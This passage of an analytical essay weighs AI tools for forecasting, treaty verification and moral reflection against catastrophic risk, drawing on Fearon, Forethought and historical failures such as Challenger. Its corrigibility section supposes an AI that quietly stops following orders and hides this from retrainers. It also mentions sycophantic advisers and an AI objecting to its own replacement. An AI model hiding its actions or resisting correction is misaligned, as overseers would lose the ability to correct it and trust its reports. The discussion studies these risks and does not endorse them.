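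More accurate forecasts could make this kind of war more likely. If B had wrongly believed that the balance of power would stay the same, it would have had no reason to attack, and a forecasting tool that corrected the mistake would have given it one. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's account to states competing to build superintelligent AI. It argues that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them succeeds.

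Fearon's work shows that well-informed states can end up at war, but not how often they do. He set aside wars that begin because leaders are biased or can't cope with complexity, and better tools might well help with those. He also set aside wars in which leaders gain while their citizens suffer, though he thought such wars very important in practice. Better information might prevent those wars if it reached the citizens, but not if it reached only the leaders.

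### Racing despite the danger

A race to build powerful AI can have a similar structure without any fighting. Suppose two states value winning the race at 1, losing it to the other state at 0.5, and an AI takeover at 0. If both race, there is a 20% chance of takeover, and otherwise each is equally likely to win. If only one slows down, it is certain to lose the race, and its rival's haste still creates a 15% chance of takeover. If both slow down, the chance of takeover falls to 2%, and each is again equally likely to win.

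| | Rival races | Rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| State races | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| State slows down | 0.425 | 0.735 |

Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 0.60 each, although each would get 0.735 if they slowed down together. Both states already accurately estimate the takeover risk at 20%, so telling them the figure again wouldn't change anything.

A different correction might help. If the states learned that losing to their rival would be worth 0.95 rather than 0.5, each would do better by slowing down, whatever the other did. Against a racing rival, for example, racing would be worth 0.78 and slowing down about 0.81. An exaggerated fear of losing can therefore keep a race going, just as underestimating the takeover risk can. Forecasters could study both, though some rivals really would be dangerous if they won.

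Finnveden names races of this kind as a major source of takeover risk, alongside people underestimating that risk. He expects that a government that took the risk seriously would stop a race between its own companies. He finds it less obvious how rival states would stop racing each other, but he is fairly optimistic that they would manage to if all of them put the chance of takeover at 20% or more.

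Opinion polls suggest that concern about AI, at least, is already widespread. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In another September poll, by Quinnipiac, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), leaders of frontier AI companies were also calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, but President Trump resisted one because he feared that China would gain an advantage.

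Development has nonetheless continued, as one would expect if the main obstacle were competition rather than ignorance, but the polls don't prove that it is. A person who is "somewhat concerned" might put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or at 30%, and only one of those estimates can be well calibrated. Voters also don't make the decisions, and the officials who do may still underestimate the danger. American opinion isn't typical either. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup asked.

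All this is a reason to choose a lower value of e in the formula. If competition between well-informed rivals causes most of the risk, e might be nearer 0.2 than 0.6, and better forecasts alone would do little to reduce that risk.

### Tools for negotiation and verification

Supporters of AI for epistemics can reply that AI may also help rivals reach and keep agreements. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* proposes three kinds of coordination tool that are relevant to Fearon's two explanations.

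Automated negotiation addresses the problem of private information. Each side could give its secrets to an AI mediator, which would search for an acceptable deal and reveal only its proposal. In the $100 game, the mediator could look at both sides' military plans and tell them only that their chances were about even. Each side would then see that war was worth $30 to it, not $80. But each side would be as tempted to mislead the mediator as to mislead its rival, so the mediator would need a way to check what they told it.

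Verification tools could do some of that checking. An AI arms inspector might examine a laboratory or data centre and report only whether its owner was keeping to the treaty, which would reassure states that refuse human inspectors for fear of spies. "Structured transparency" extends the idea to other activities. For example, monitors could look for signs of weapons-building without otherwise exposing people's private lives.

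Verification can detect a broken promise without preventing it. It helps most when it gives the other side time to respond, or when it stops the balance of power from shifting at all. Fearon compares states that gain a large advantage from striking first to two gunslingers without a sheriff. Each prefers peace to a fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back, and detecting the shot would come too late to help the victim. In the earlier example, B attacks because its chance of victory is about to fall from 70% to 20%. If both states could confirm that neither was pulling ahead, B's chance would stay at about 70%, and it could accept a settlement without fearing next year's demands.

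Forethought also suggests that sufficiently reliable AI systems could enforce parts of a treaty. That would address commitment problems more directly, but governments would have to give AI real power over themselves. Forethought warns that tools for making binding commitments could start a race to make credible threats, or lead humanity to bind itself to important choices before it is wise enough to make them well.

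Adoption is an even greater obstacle for these tools, because an agreement needs every important party. Suppose conflicts between well-informed rivals account for another 0.3 of the original 10% risk, and that coordination tools would resolve half of them if both sides took part. If each side has an independent 30% chance of accepting the tools, the chance that both accept is only 9%. The tools would then remove 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.0135 of the original risk, lowering the total from 9.1% to just under 9.0%. If each side would accept whenever the other did, the chance that both accept would be 30% and the risk would fall to about 8.7%. So it may be worth trying to persuade rivals to accept the same system, even if it performs somewhat worse.

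### AI advisers as a way out of the race

Some AI safety researchers hope AI advisers could provide an "offramp", a way for competitors to leave the race before it ends in disaster. Leaders will increasingly ask AI systems to analyse policies and predict their effects. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion is dangerous, an honest and sufficiently capable adviser should recognise the danger and warn its users. If rivals then received the same warning from systems they trusted, they could base an agreement on that shared assessment.

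This argument works only if AI advisers become good at strategy before they or other AI systems become too powerful to control. That order isn't guaranteed. Strategic advice is much harder to score than mathematics or code, so AI could become very good at AI research while still giving poor advice on whether to continue it.

Commercial pressure could also distort the advice. A company building more powerful AI has a reason to train its models not to raise concerns about that work, and a sycophantic AI adviser might tell a leader who wants to continue that the risks are manageable. An AI system might also have its own reason to object to the work, since the next generation would replace it. Its warning could still be correct, but users would need to check the argument.

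Good advice may not be enough if it reaches only some competitors. Different AI systems could give different warnings, and leaders differ in how much risk they will accept. If one state follows a cautious adviser while its rival keeps racing, the cautious state ends up with 0.425 in the example above, the worst of the four outcomes. An adviser that accounted for this might recommend slowing down only as part of an agreement that both sides could verify.

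## The argument that moral reflection improves a surviving future

Even if rival states agree to slow down, nobody starts a war, and no AI system escapes human control, people will still have to decide what to do with the future. The argument for better moral reflection is that they could get this badly wrong without realizing it, and that AI could help them see their mistakes.

### A pleasant future with one serious flaw

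In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings hardly suffer. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even this future could miss out on most of the value it might have achieved.

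Their clearest example is the treatment of digital minds, which may one day greatly outnumber biological ones. If people own them as they own software today, the owners might give them much worse lives than they could have had. Ownership might also be wrong in itself, even if they enjoy their work, and switching them off might amount to death on an enormous scale. But giving them full rights could also be a mistake, because they could multiply quickly, outvote humans and decide how society is run. That would be a disaster if human values have some special importance. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that, although he is a moral philosopher, he has no clue what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

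Theories of wellbeing raise a similar problem. Today they mostly have the same practical implications, because health and money help people on any theory. But a civilisation that could design new minds might fill the future with "happiness machines" that feel constant bliss but have no friendships, knowledge or freedom. That future would be extremely good if only conscious experience matters, but it would lose almost all of its potential value if friendship and knowledge matter in their own right.

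To explain how one flaw could do so much damage, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest treating the value of the future as a product of several independent factors, each between 0 and 1. Suppose there are five, and a society scores 0.9 on four of them but 0.1 on its treatment of digital minds. Its average score is 0.74, but the product is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.066

If each of five factors is equally likely to score anywhere between 0 and 1, their product averages 0.031, while the luckiest one in a thousand futures reach about 0.48. The average future therefore scores about 6.5% of that.

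The result depends on multiplying. If good things simply added up, the same society would keep 74% of the possible value. Multiplying fits some cases better. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that chronic pain can spoil a life that is otherwise going well. But a city with splendid parks and poor museums is still pleasant, which is closer to adding. Nobody has shown that multiplying better describes the future as a whole.

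### Views on which comfort is enough

Many people would say that a common-sense utopia, a future with happiness, freedom and plenty, has little left to gain. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the argument, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that intuition favours this view. They measure value through gambles. One future is twice as good as another if a 50% chance of it, with extinction otherwise, is as good as the other for certain. So anyone who thinks the common-sense utopia achieves less than a tenth of what is possible must prefer a 10% chance of the best future, and a 90% chance of extinction, to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Most people's intuitions strongly favour the guaranteed utopia.

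Forethought replies that few moral theories support the intuition when spelled out. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, a perfect society confined to the Milky Way would achieve about one twenty-billionth of what is possible, since around 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Other theories put a ceiling on value, so more galaxies of happy lives eventually add very little. Suppose such a theory counts good and bad separately, and one solar system of happy lives gets halfway to the ceiling. One solar system of misery would then take away just as much, half the maximum value, however well things went around the other 10²² or so stars.

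These concerns matter little only under a moral theory that sets a low ceiling on the value humanity can add and subtracts bad from good before applying that ceiling. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such a theory has strange results. Under it, if good and bad were evenly balanced across millions of galaxies, adding one happy solar system would turn a worthless future into a mostly great one.

Readers could just as well conclude that this way of measuring the future is flawed. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* objects that longtermists would have to call a peaceful paradise on Earth a catastrophe, even if it lasted hundreds of millions of years. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse grants that relaxed views are "not totally doomed" and says it would be a mistake to think of a future as barren just because it is worth only a tiny fraction of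 the best one.

If the common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 of the best future, perfect moral insight could add only 0.2. Forethought gives the example of someone who divides their confidence equally between three theories that value this utopia at 0.8, 0.8 and 0.0001. The average is 0.53, which leaves 0.47 to gain, though other ways of combining the theories give very different answers.

Reflection would still matter on the relaxed views, because animals and digital beings hardly suffer in the common-sense utopia. A rich society that never asked whether its digital workers could suffer might not reach even that utopia. This argument is more modest than the one about distant galaxies and relies much less on controversial philosophy.

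### Moral catastrophes that nobody noticed

Past societies often failed to ask such questions. Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that present-day Western societies are probably failing too. By a moral catastrophe he means serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of society share responsibility.

Williams's first argument is inductive. Nearly every past society oppressed people because of their race, sex, religion or parentage, fought needless wars, or tortured prisoners. Williams admits that he is no historian, but he suspects that many of the people responsible sincerely thought they were acting well. The Romans were proud of being civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they kept slaves and crucified people without seeing how far they still had to go. Williams thinks people today are in the same position, and that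 it would be naive to assume they are the first generation to get everything right.

An optimist might answer that people are getting better at this. *Moral Catastrophes and Progress* (2020), a blog post, cites the philosopher Michael Huemer's view that the decline of slavery and torture shows humanity moving towards objectively correct values. The post nevertheless reaches Williams's conclusion, because people who are still improving probably have more to improve. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by MacAskill and Moorhouse, gives a reason to doubt the optimist's evidence. People learn their values from their own time, so they will naturally judge that history has moved in the right direction.

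Williams's second argument is that a society can go wrong in many ways. Suppose someone is 95% sure that their society isn't making a catastrophic mistake about prisons, 95% sure about world poverty, and so on for fifteen independent issues. The chance that it is making none of these mistakes is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, so it is more likely than not making at least one. Williams considers these figures conservative.

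The result depends heavily on the assumption that the judgements are independent. If all fifteen rested on one shared belief, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of no mistake would be 95%. If no two of the mistakes could happen at once, as with punishing criminals too harshly and punishing them too leniently, the chance would be only 25%. The argument doesn't establish a particular number, but it shows that confidence in each judgement can't justify equal confidence that all fifteen are right.

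A society also can't play safe on every issue, because it might be fighting too many foreign wars, or too few to rescue people from tyrants. Williams therefore recommends preparing for a moral mistake before anyone knows what it is. He says society should find its errors sooner, through faster progress in science and ethics, and keep enough wealth and flexibility to change course afterwards. He thinks this deserves sacrifices on the scale of a war effort, though he accepts that some of them might also turn out to be wrong.

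### Why comfort makes mistakes harder to correct

Losing a war or running out of food forces a government to ask what went wrong, but a comfortable society with a moral flaw may never face such a crisis. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that much past progress against discrimination and cruelty came because the victims protested, went on strike and argued their case. Chickens and people who haven't been created can't do this, and developers could design digital minds that never complain. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill expects AI companies to train their systems not to demand rights, so that the companies can keep owning the systems and profiting from their work.

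The people who benefit from an injustice would also lose something by ending it. In a society where unpaid digital workers produce nearly everything and each household lives on a share of the proceeds, paying the workers would make every voter poorer. Williams notes that slave-owners in the American South were right that abolition would damage their economy. They were wrong to think that this damage could outweigh the case for ending slavery.

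Lock-in could then make the mistake permanent. Williams's example is the Corwin Amendment to the US Constitution, which Congress passed in 1861 to keep the southern states from seceding. If the states had ratified it, the federal government could not have abolished slavery, and no later amendment could have changed that. MacAskill fears that advanced AI could enforce laws indefinitely. He proposes that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them, and cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones after five years.

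Such delays would give people time to reflect, which they may otherwise have very little of. MacAskill expects widespread space settlement to start perhaps a few years after people realise it is coming. He thinks the first country or company to seize resources in space might keep them indefinitely.

A rich and peaceful society may have little reason to look for its moral mistakes, but it has the means to correct them. Williams points out that a society struggling to survive can't afford to compensate victims or retrain workers, and MacAskill expects that people who had lived through a global catastrophe would be less trusting and less open-minded.

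### How AI could help people look

MacAskill uses the term "deliberative AI" for tools that help people reason and make decisions, individually or together. People could use them to work out what a moral principle implies. Suppose a legislator proposes that owners may switch off a digital worker if it agrees. An AI system could point out that owners could train workers to agree to anything, and that the same principle would allow someone to kill a person they had brainwashed into agreeing. The legislator could then revise the principle or knowingly accept the consequence.

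AI could also separate the factual parts of a moral disagreement from the rest. Forethought gives the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different social consequences. An AI system could ask each of them what they would think if the other's prediction were true. Their answers would show that they need better evidence about the consequences rather than more moral argument. In other disagreements, people might still disagree after answering such a question, and they would then know that evidence about the consequences wouldn't settle the matter.

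Another use would be to test ways of deliberating before adopting them. MacAskill suggests using realistic simulations to compare decision-making procedures for new institutions. Designers might simulate an assembly in which 10% of members care intensely about an issue and the rest hardly care, and compare simple majority voting with rules that let members express how strongly they feel. Simulations could show which procedures ignore minorities or are easy to manipulate, but not which one reaches the right moral answer. Institutions may also fail to adopt better procedures. Researchers have known for decades of voting systems better than the common one in which each voter picks a single candidate, but MacAskill knows of no major institution that has made significant use of this research.

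He admits that AI could also make deliberation worse, by flooding people with new ideas or by producing sophisticated arguments for false claims. But he guesses, without giving data, that society is more likely to rely on AI advice too little than too much, because of distrust, bureaucratic rules and the speed of events.

### Wanting whatever is in fact good

None of these tools would help someone who isn't prepared to change their mind. Philosophers distinguish between wanting a particular thing one believes is good and wanting to do good *de dicto*, which means wanting to do whatever is in fact good. Suppose Alice gives to a cancer charity because she thinks it is the best use of her money. If she learned that another cause would do more good but kept giving to the cancer charity, she would care about fighting cancer and only happen to believe that this was best. If she switched, she would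 be motivated at least partly by the good *de dicto*. MacAskill and Moorhouse think few people today act as if they were ignorant of important moral truths and wanted to discover them.

MacAskill would like some AI systems to have this motivation because they would give users more accurate moral advice, and because any future that AI came to control would be better. He adds that it is probably easier to give an AI a good enough method of moral inquiry than a good enough list of moral values. An agent with a slightly wrong method might notice the method's faults and eventually reach the right view, but an agent with slightly wrong values will usually try to preserve them.

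For example, suppose one society follows a fixed list of answers to 100 moral questions, 5 of them wrong. Another starts with 20 wrong answers but corrects a fifth of its remaining mistakes every decade. After seven decades it has about 4 wrong, fewer than the first. But if its inquiries also introduce two new mistakes each decade, its total never falls below 10, and the society with the fixed list stays ahead. MacAskill's argument therefore requires a method that corrects mistakes faster than it makes them. Treating every doubt as a temptation to resist clearly isn't such a method, because a community that does this will never find out that it was wrong.

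### Whether reflection would lead to agreement

Even people who inquire sincerely might reach different moral views. Forethought compares today's moral agreement to two people who start from the same spot and each walk ten metres. They are still close together, but they could be far apart after 100 miles. People who think only happiness matters and people who think only satisfied preferences matter can agree today on curing diseases, but they would want very different futures if they had the power to redesign minds.

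Agreement on a general theory might not be enough either. Two people who wanted to maximise happiness would still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences are best, and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason why people who started from different intuitions would reach the same precise answers, unless they were discovering objective facts. If such facts exist, the correct morality might seem so strange that most people would refuse to act on it.

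Their own reply is that people can trade. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, while a minority wants to fill as much of the universe as possible with happy beings. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes the other galaxies, each group gets nearly everything it wants. The groups could also create things they both value, such as a society of blissful and wise people. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, below 1% of what was possible. Arguments of this kind helped move his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

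Trade works badly between groups that want the same resources for incompatible purposes, such as the worshippers of rival gods. It also lets people profit from threats. Someone who didn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless those who did care paid. And if only a few people hold power, there may be nobody among them with the right moral view for the others to trade with. MacAskill therefore sets a more modest goal than agreement. He calls it "viatopia", a state of society in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can flourish, and people make major decisions thoughtfully while many futures are still open. AI that helped people understand and bargain with their opponents would be useful for this even if it never changed anyone's values.

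### Moral error without moral facts

Williams assumes there are objective moral facts, and says people who deny this can escape his argument. An anti-realist, who thinks there are no such facts, can still worry about falling short of the values they would hold after ideal reflection. Some past wrongs can be understood as this kind of failure. A persecutor who acted on a false belief about a conspiracy, or broke his own principles, might have seen his mistake if he had reflected.

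But some persecutors might have reflected carefully and approved of what they were doing. A realist can say they were still wrong. An anti-realist can condemn them and try to stop them, but can't say they made a mistake by their own standards. People also differ in how they would want to reflect, such as how much they trust their intuitions and how far they are willing to move from their present views. Forethought doubts that any one way of reflecting could be objectively correct if nothing else in ethics is.

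The practical difference between moral realism and anti-realism is smaller than it sounds, because both realists and anti-realists have reason to want AI that exposes false beliefs and contradictions. They differ on whether to expect a single answer once those errors are corrected, and therefore on how much to worry if reflective people still disagree.

### Telling good philosophy from persuasive philosophy

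Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and decision theory, thinks there is an earlier problem. To know whether an AI system is helping people reflect well, someone must know what good philosophical reasoning is. Nobody has settled that question, which belongs to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai compares philosophy as traditionally practised to a debate that never ends. If a decisive objection could always come in the next round, the argument that is winning when people stop listening may be a bad one.

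The discussion under *AI doing philosophy AI generating hands* raises two further difficulties. Philosophers from different traditions can dismiss each other's work as not philosophy, so a developer who collects examples of good philosophy for training is taking sides. The other difficulty is that an AI system can be dangerous when it seems to have improved at philosophy much more than it has. A system that is obviously bad at philosophy poses little danger, because hardly anyone will trust it.

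*Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for Forethought by the pseudonymous Bentham's Bulldog, is more hopeful. It argues that people know many things they can't check, such as that the universe did not appear five minutes ago complete with false evidence of its age, and that AI could probably acquire whatever ability gives people this knowledge.

The essay describes two ways to get there. In the first, human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, not on their conclusions. The best systems then grade the next generation, and so on. This would work if recognising good philosophy is easier than producing it, as it seems to be for people, and remains easier at every level. Moorhouse, in a Forethought podcast, doubted that repeated self-evaluation works well enough. If the human philosophers mistook elegance for truth, each generation of AI systems might learn to be more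 elegant rather than more accurate.

The second plan comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several very capable systems with different ways of forming beliefs. One might give more weight to intuitions and another to simple theories. They would test which did best in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask those systems about ethics. This is a more concrete form of Finnveden's hope that methods will transfer from questions with known answers. The plan's weakness is that two systems could do equally well in physics and still disagree about whether a very simple mind's suffering matters, and the test would give no reason to favour either. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that correct moral views may require the right starting intuitions.

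The essay would count agreement among several methods as evidence that they were tracking the truth. That evidence would be fairly weak if the systems had all learned from the same human writing, since they might share its mistakes. Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance that AI could in principle discover the right answers to important moral questions at about 60%, and thinks it would probably get closer than humans even if it failed. Dai's worry also applies to the second claim, because people would need some way to tell that the AI had come closer. Forethought's June 2026 interview with Dai, *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, still discussed whether humanity must solve metaphilosophy before it can trust AI with such questions.

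### Whether powerful people would listen

Even if an AI system gave excellent moral advice, people might not seek it or act on it. Leaders usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is mistaken. Ordinary people do much the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine someone who is buying their partner a birthday present and suspects that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they would decide to spend the money on strangers. Few people would cancel the present. Someone might also avoid hearing a moral argument if they expected it to change their behaviour.

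One hopeful answer is that people will be much richer. Someone who already has everything they want for themselves might spend the rest on doing good, even if they cared about it only slightly. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this seriously, but giving by today's billionaires is weak evidence for it. At a 5% return, their combined wealth of about $16 trillion brings in $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion, or roughly 6% of that return. Some people may also have selfish wishes that never run out, such as owning more galaxies than a rival.

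Trade could again help. If treating digital minds well were cheap, a minority who cared about them could pay an indifferent majority to do it. The advice would then need to persuade only some of the people with power, as long as the others were willing to bargain.

### Moral AI and correctable AI

Another way to reach unwilling leaders would be to build AI advisers that don't simply do as they are told. MacAskill compares a president whose advisers have moral character with one surrounded by yes-men, and wants AI that pushes back on its users where appropriate. He also thinks good values would help if AI systems took control, because systems that cared about people might leave humans a flourishing society on Earth.

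Moral reflection by AI systems can conflict with another aim of AI safety, which is to make systems "corrigible", meaning that they accept human attempts to correct them or shut them down. Suppose an AI system that buys food for a country's schools concludes that factory farming is a moral catastrophe. A corrigible system could tell the minister so and go on following instructions. It would not quietly stop ordering chicken and hide this from anyone who might retrain it. But the more certain a system is of its conclusion, the more reason it has to protect that conclusion from correction.

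Correcting the system allows a great wrong to continue if it is right about the chickens, but if it is wrong and goes uncorrected, an unaccountable machine has overruled an elected government. Nobody yet knows how to tell good moral reasoning from reasoning that is merely persuasive, so people couldn't be confident whether the system was right. That is a strong reason to insist on corrigibility first, and MacAskill agrees that corrigibility lowers the risk of an AI takeover and allows more time for other approaches. An AI system that was uncertain about ethics might also have more reason to accept correction, because it would account for the chance that it was wrong.

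Corrigibility still has a moral drawback, because it leaves the outcome to whoever corrects the AI. MacAskill doubts that companies will build AI that searches for moral truth, since they want predictable products that avoid controversy. A speaker on the Forethought podcast raised a related danger, that people might keep rejecting moral conclusions because they seem weird and so lock in something mediocre. The abolition of slavery would have seemed weird to most Romans, and a corrigible AI adviser in Rome could have argued for it only as long as its owners allowed.

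## Historical decisions that better reasoning might have changed

The arguments about survival and flourishing both assume that people would often choose differently if they understood more. There is some historical evidence on how often they would. Qureshi cites the weak response to early COVID-19 warnings and wars that all sides later regretted as cases where people fell far short of what seems obviously necessary in hindsight.

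A bad outcome doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly. Better reasoning tools would probably have changed little unless the necessary information was available in time and the people in charge wanted to avoid the outcome, had time to use a better analysis, and would have listened to it.

### The Bay of Pigs and the Cuban missile crisis

In April 1961, about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days. The CIA's inspector general, Lyman Kirkpatrick, then spent almost six months interviewing officials and reading the records. According to the National Security Archive (2026), a research group that publishes declassified documents, he concluded that the plan depended on the assumption of Richard Bissell, the official in charge, that the invasion would work "like a deus ex machina". Deseret News' *Secret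 Document Blames CIA for Bay of Pigs* quotes his finding that CIA leaders never told President Kennedy that success had become doubtful.

The CIA had the information Kennedy needed, but it didn't reach him. Vague language made this worse. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had told Kennedy the plan had a "fair chance" of success, and an officer who worked on their assessment later said he had meant odds of about three to one against. Kennedy had been president for three months, long enough to order a sceptical review, and he didn't want a humiliating defeat.

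It is less clear that Kennedy would have cancelled the invasion. He had promised voters a tougher policy on Cuba, and if he had disbanded the exiles, hundreds of angry men would have gone home and told everyone he had lost his nerve. Kirkpatrick's survey doesn't settle the matter, because it covers only the CIA's performance. According to a CIA history, Kirkpatrick claimed that the agency's director had ordered him to stay out of national policy. Many CIA officials and exiles blamed Kennedy for refusing further air strikes. In *Memorandum from CIA Inspector General Kirkpatrick to CIA Director McCone*, Kirkpatrick himself partly blamed the government for not recognising how large the task was and for being unwilling to commit enough resources.

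The psychologist Irving Janis wondered how such able people could have accepted such a poor plan. According to Yale Alumni Magazine, they reminded him of the ordinary groups he studied, whose members sought agreement when they felt strong solidarity. He called this "groupthink" and found it in other failures too, including Pearl Harbor and the escalation in Vietnam.

Janis's main contrasting case was the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which many of the same people handled much better. After a spy plane photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba, Kennedy kept the discovery secret for almost a week while a committee argued over what to do. He brought in outside experts, had subgroups criticise each other's plans, and sometimes stayed away so that people would speak freely. Several members at first favoured an air strike, but Kennedy chose a naval blockade and then a settlement. The Soviet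 Union withdrew the missiles, while the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey.

This is the closest thing in these cases to an experiment, but more than the procedure had changed. By 1962 Kennedy had more experience and less faith in confident experts, and the danger of nuclear war was obvious to everyone. Much of the evidence that came out in the 25 years after Janis published his account of 1961, in declassified documents and memoirs, doesn't support it. *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) instead proposes a "runaway norm", in which a group's commitment to a course of action keeps escalating. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed case studies and laboratory tests and judged groupthink valuable mainly as a source of ideas for research.

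Even with the better procedure, the committee did not know that the Soviet force in Cuba had 98 tactical nuclear warheads for use against an invasion (National Security Archive, 2013). Eighty were for cruise missiles, which American analysts had mistaken for a conventional coastal defence weapon. Some of these missiles were 15 miles from the US naval base at Guantánamo, according to the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. On 27 October, the Joint Chiefs recommended air strikes and an invasion. Military planners expected 18,500 American casualties in the first ten days, assuming no nuclear explosions. Former officials learned of the tactical warheads only in 1992.

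Historians still disagree about whether Soviet commanders could have fired these weapons on their own authority. Moscow expressly forbade it on 27 October, which suggests Soviet leaders feared the commanders might do so. The National Security Archive thinks the troops would very likely have used them if the Americans had landed.

Better reasoning might have revealed the danger from nuclear warheads in Cuba, even though no analysis could have revealed their exact number. American intelligence never detected any warheads there, yet planners assumed that the long-range missiles had them. They discounted the possibility that the short-range weapons did too, even after photographs on 25 October showed a launcher that could fire nuclear rockets. A careful reviewer could have asked why they interpreted the same lack of evidence differently. Kennedy avoided the danger because he chose an option that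 didn't depend on whether the short-range weapons had nuclear warheads.

### The Challenger launch

On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers and managers from NASA and the rocket manufacturer Morton Thiokol held a three-hour teleconference about whether to launch the space shuttle Challenger the next morning. The forecast for the launch was 31°F, far colder than at any previous launch. Some engineers feared that the cold would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets. Morton Thiokol still recommended launching. The next day a seal failed and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people aboard.

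*Challenger*, Cherry's University of Waterloo handout for statistics students, reproduces the graph that the participants discussed. The graph plotted the number of damaged O-rings against temperature for the seven earlier flights with damage. The coldest flight, at 53°F, had the most damage, but one of the warmest had two damaged rings. The points formed a rough U shape, and the participants concluded that past flights gave no evidence of a temperature effect.

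They had left out the 16 flights without any damage, thinking that these had nothing to add. The full record looks very different:

| Temperature at launch | Flights with O-ring damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F | 4 | 0 |
| Above 65°F | 3 | 16 |

Someone who sees only the middle column finds damage about equally often in cold and warm weather. With both columns, the damage rate is 100% in the cold and 16% in the warm. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would have been

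(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (23 × 22 × 21 × 20) = 0.004

or about 1 in 250. Anyone on the call could have worked this out on paper.

The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley later used the full record to estimate the chance of a catastrophic joint failure. It was at least 13% at 31°F, and waiting until 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%. The 13% figure is uncertain because 31°F is 22 degrees below the coldest earlier launch, but even half that risk of killing the crew would have been unacceptable.

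The Challenger launch is the clearest example in this section of a simple analytical mistake with fatal results. Everyone involved wanted the crew to survive, and they had the relevant data. Even so, a correct graph might not have stopped the launch. Morton Thiokol first advised against launching below 53°F, but after NASA officials challenged that advice, its managers reversed it over their engineers' objections. The engineers were by then expected to prove that launching was unsafe, when the safer rule would have been to require proof that it was safe. The senior NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the dispute. A tool that sent a warning directly to them might have done more good than one that improved the graph.

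### Iraq's supposed weapons

In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, mainly on the grounds that Saddam Hussein was hiding chemical, biological and perhaps nuclear weapons programmes. He had no significant stocks of such weapons, and his nuclear programme had essentially ended in 1991. President Bush's WMD Commission (2005), chaired by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, called the intelligence agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about these weapons.

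The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq traces how analysts turned a reasonable hypothesis into a presumption. Iraq had used chemical weapons before and had deceived inspectors, so they started from the idea that it was probably still hiding something. Over time, they began to require evidence that Iraq did not have weapons. When Iraq bought high-strength aluminium tubes, most agencies decided that the tubes were for enriching uranium, although they exactly matched tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared in 1996. Iraq said the new tubes were also for rockets, but analysts dismissed this as a cover story, so they would have treated either a confession or a denial as evidence of guilt.

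Nearly everything the agencies believed about mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The president's daily briefings repeated similar claims without making clear that some came from the same source. Suppose an analyst begins with even odds, and each report is three times as likely to appear if the weapons exist as if they don't. Five independent reports would raise the odds to 3⁵ = 243 to 1, a probability of 99.6%. If all five came from one informant repeating himself, the odds should be only 3 to 1, or 75%. A provenance tool, which traces claims to their sources, is meant to catch the mistake of counting one source several times.

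The commission accepted that the agencies could not have learned the whole truth, because only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to stop weapons work. But it thought the agencies could have seen how weak their evidence was and said so. Good reasoning could have left them seriously doubtful instead of nearly certain.

Doubt might not have prevented the war. The commission found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their conclusions, but it had no authority to examine how politicians used those conclusions. The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) argued that nobody could therefore tell whether the White House should have pushed the agencies harder or had already pushed too hard.

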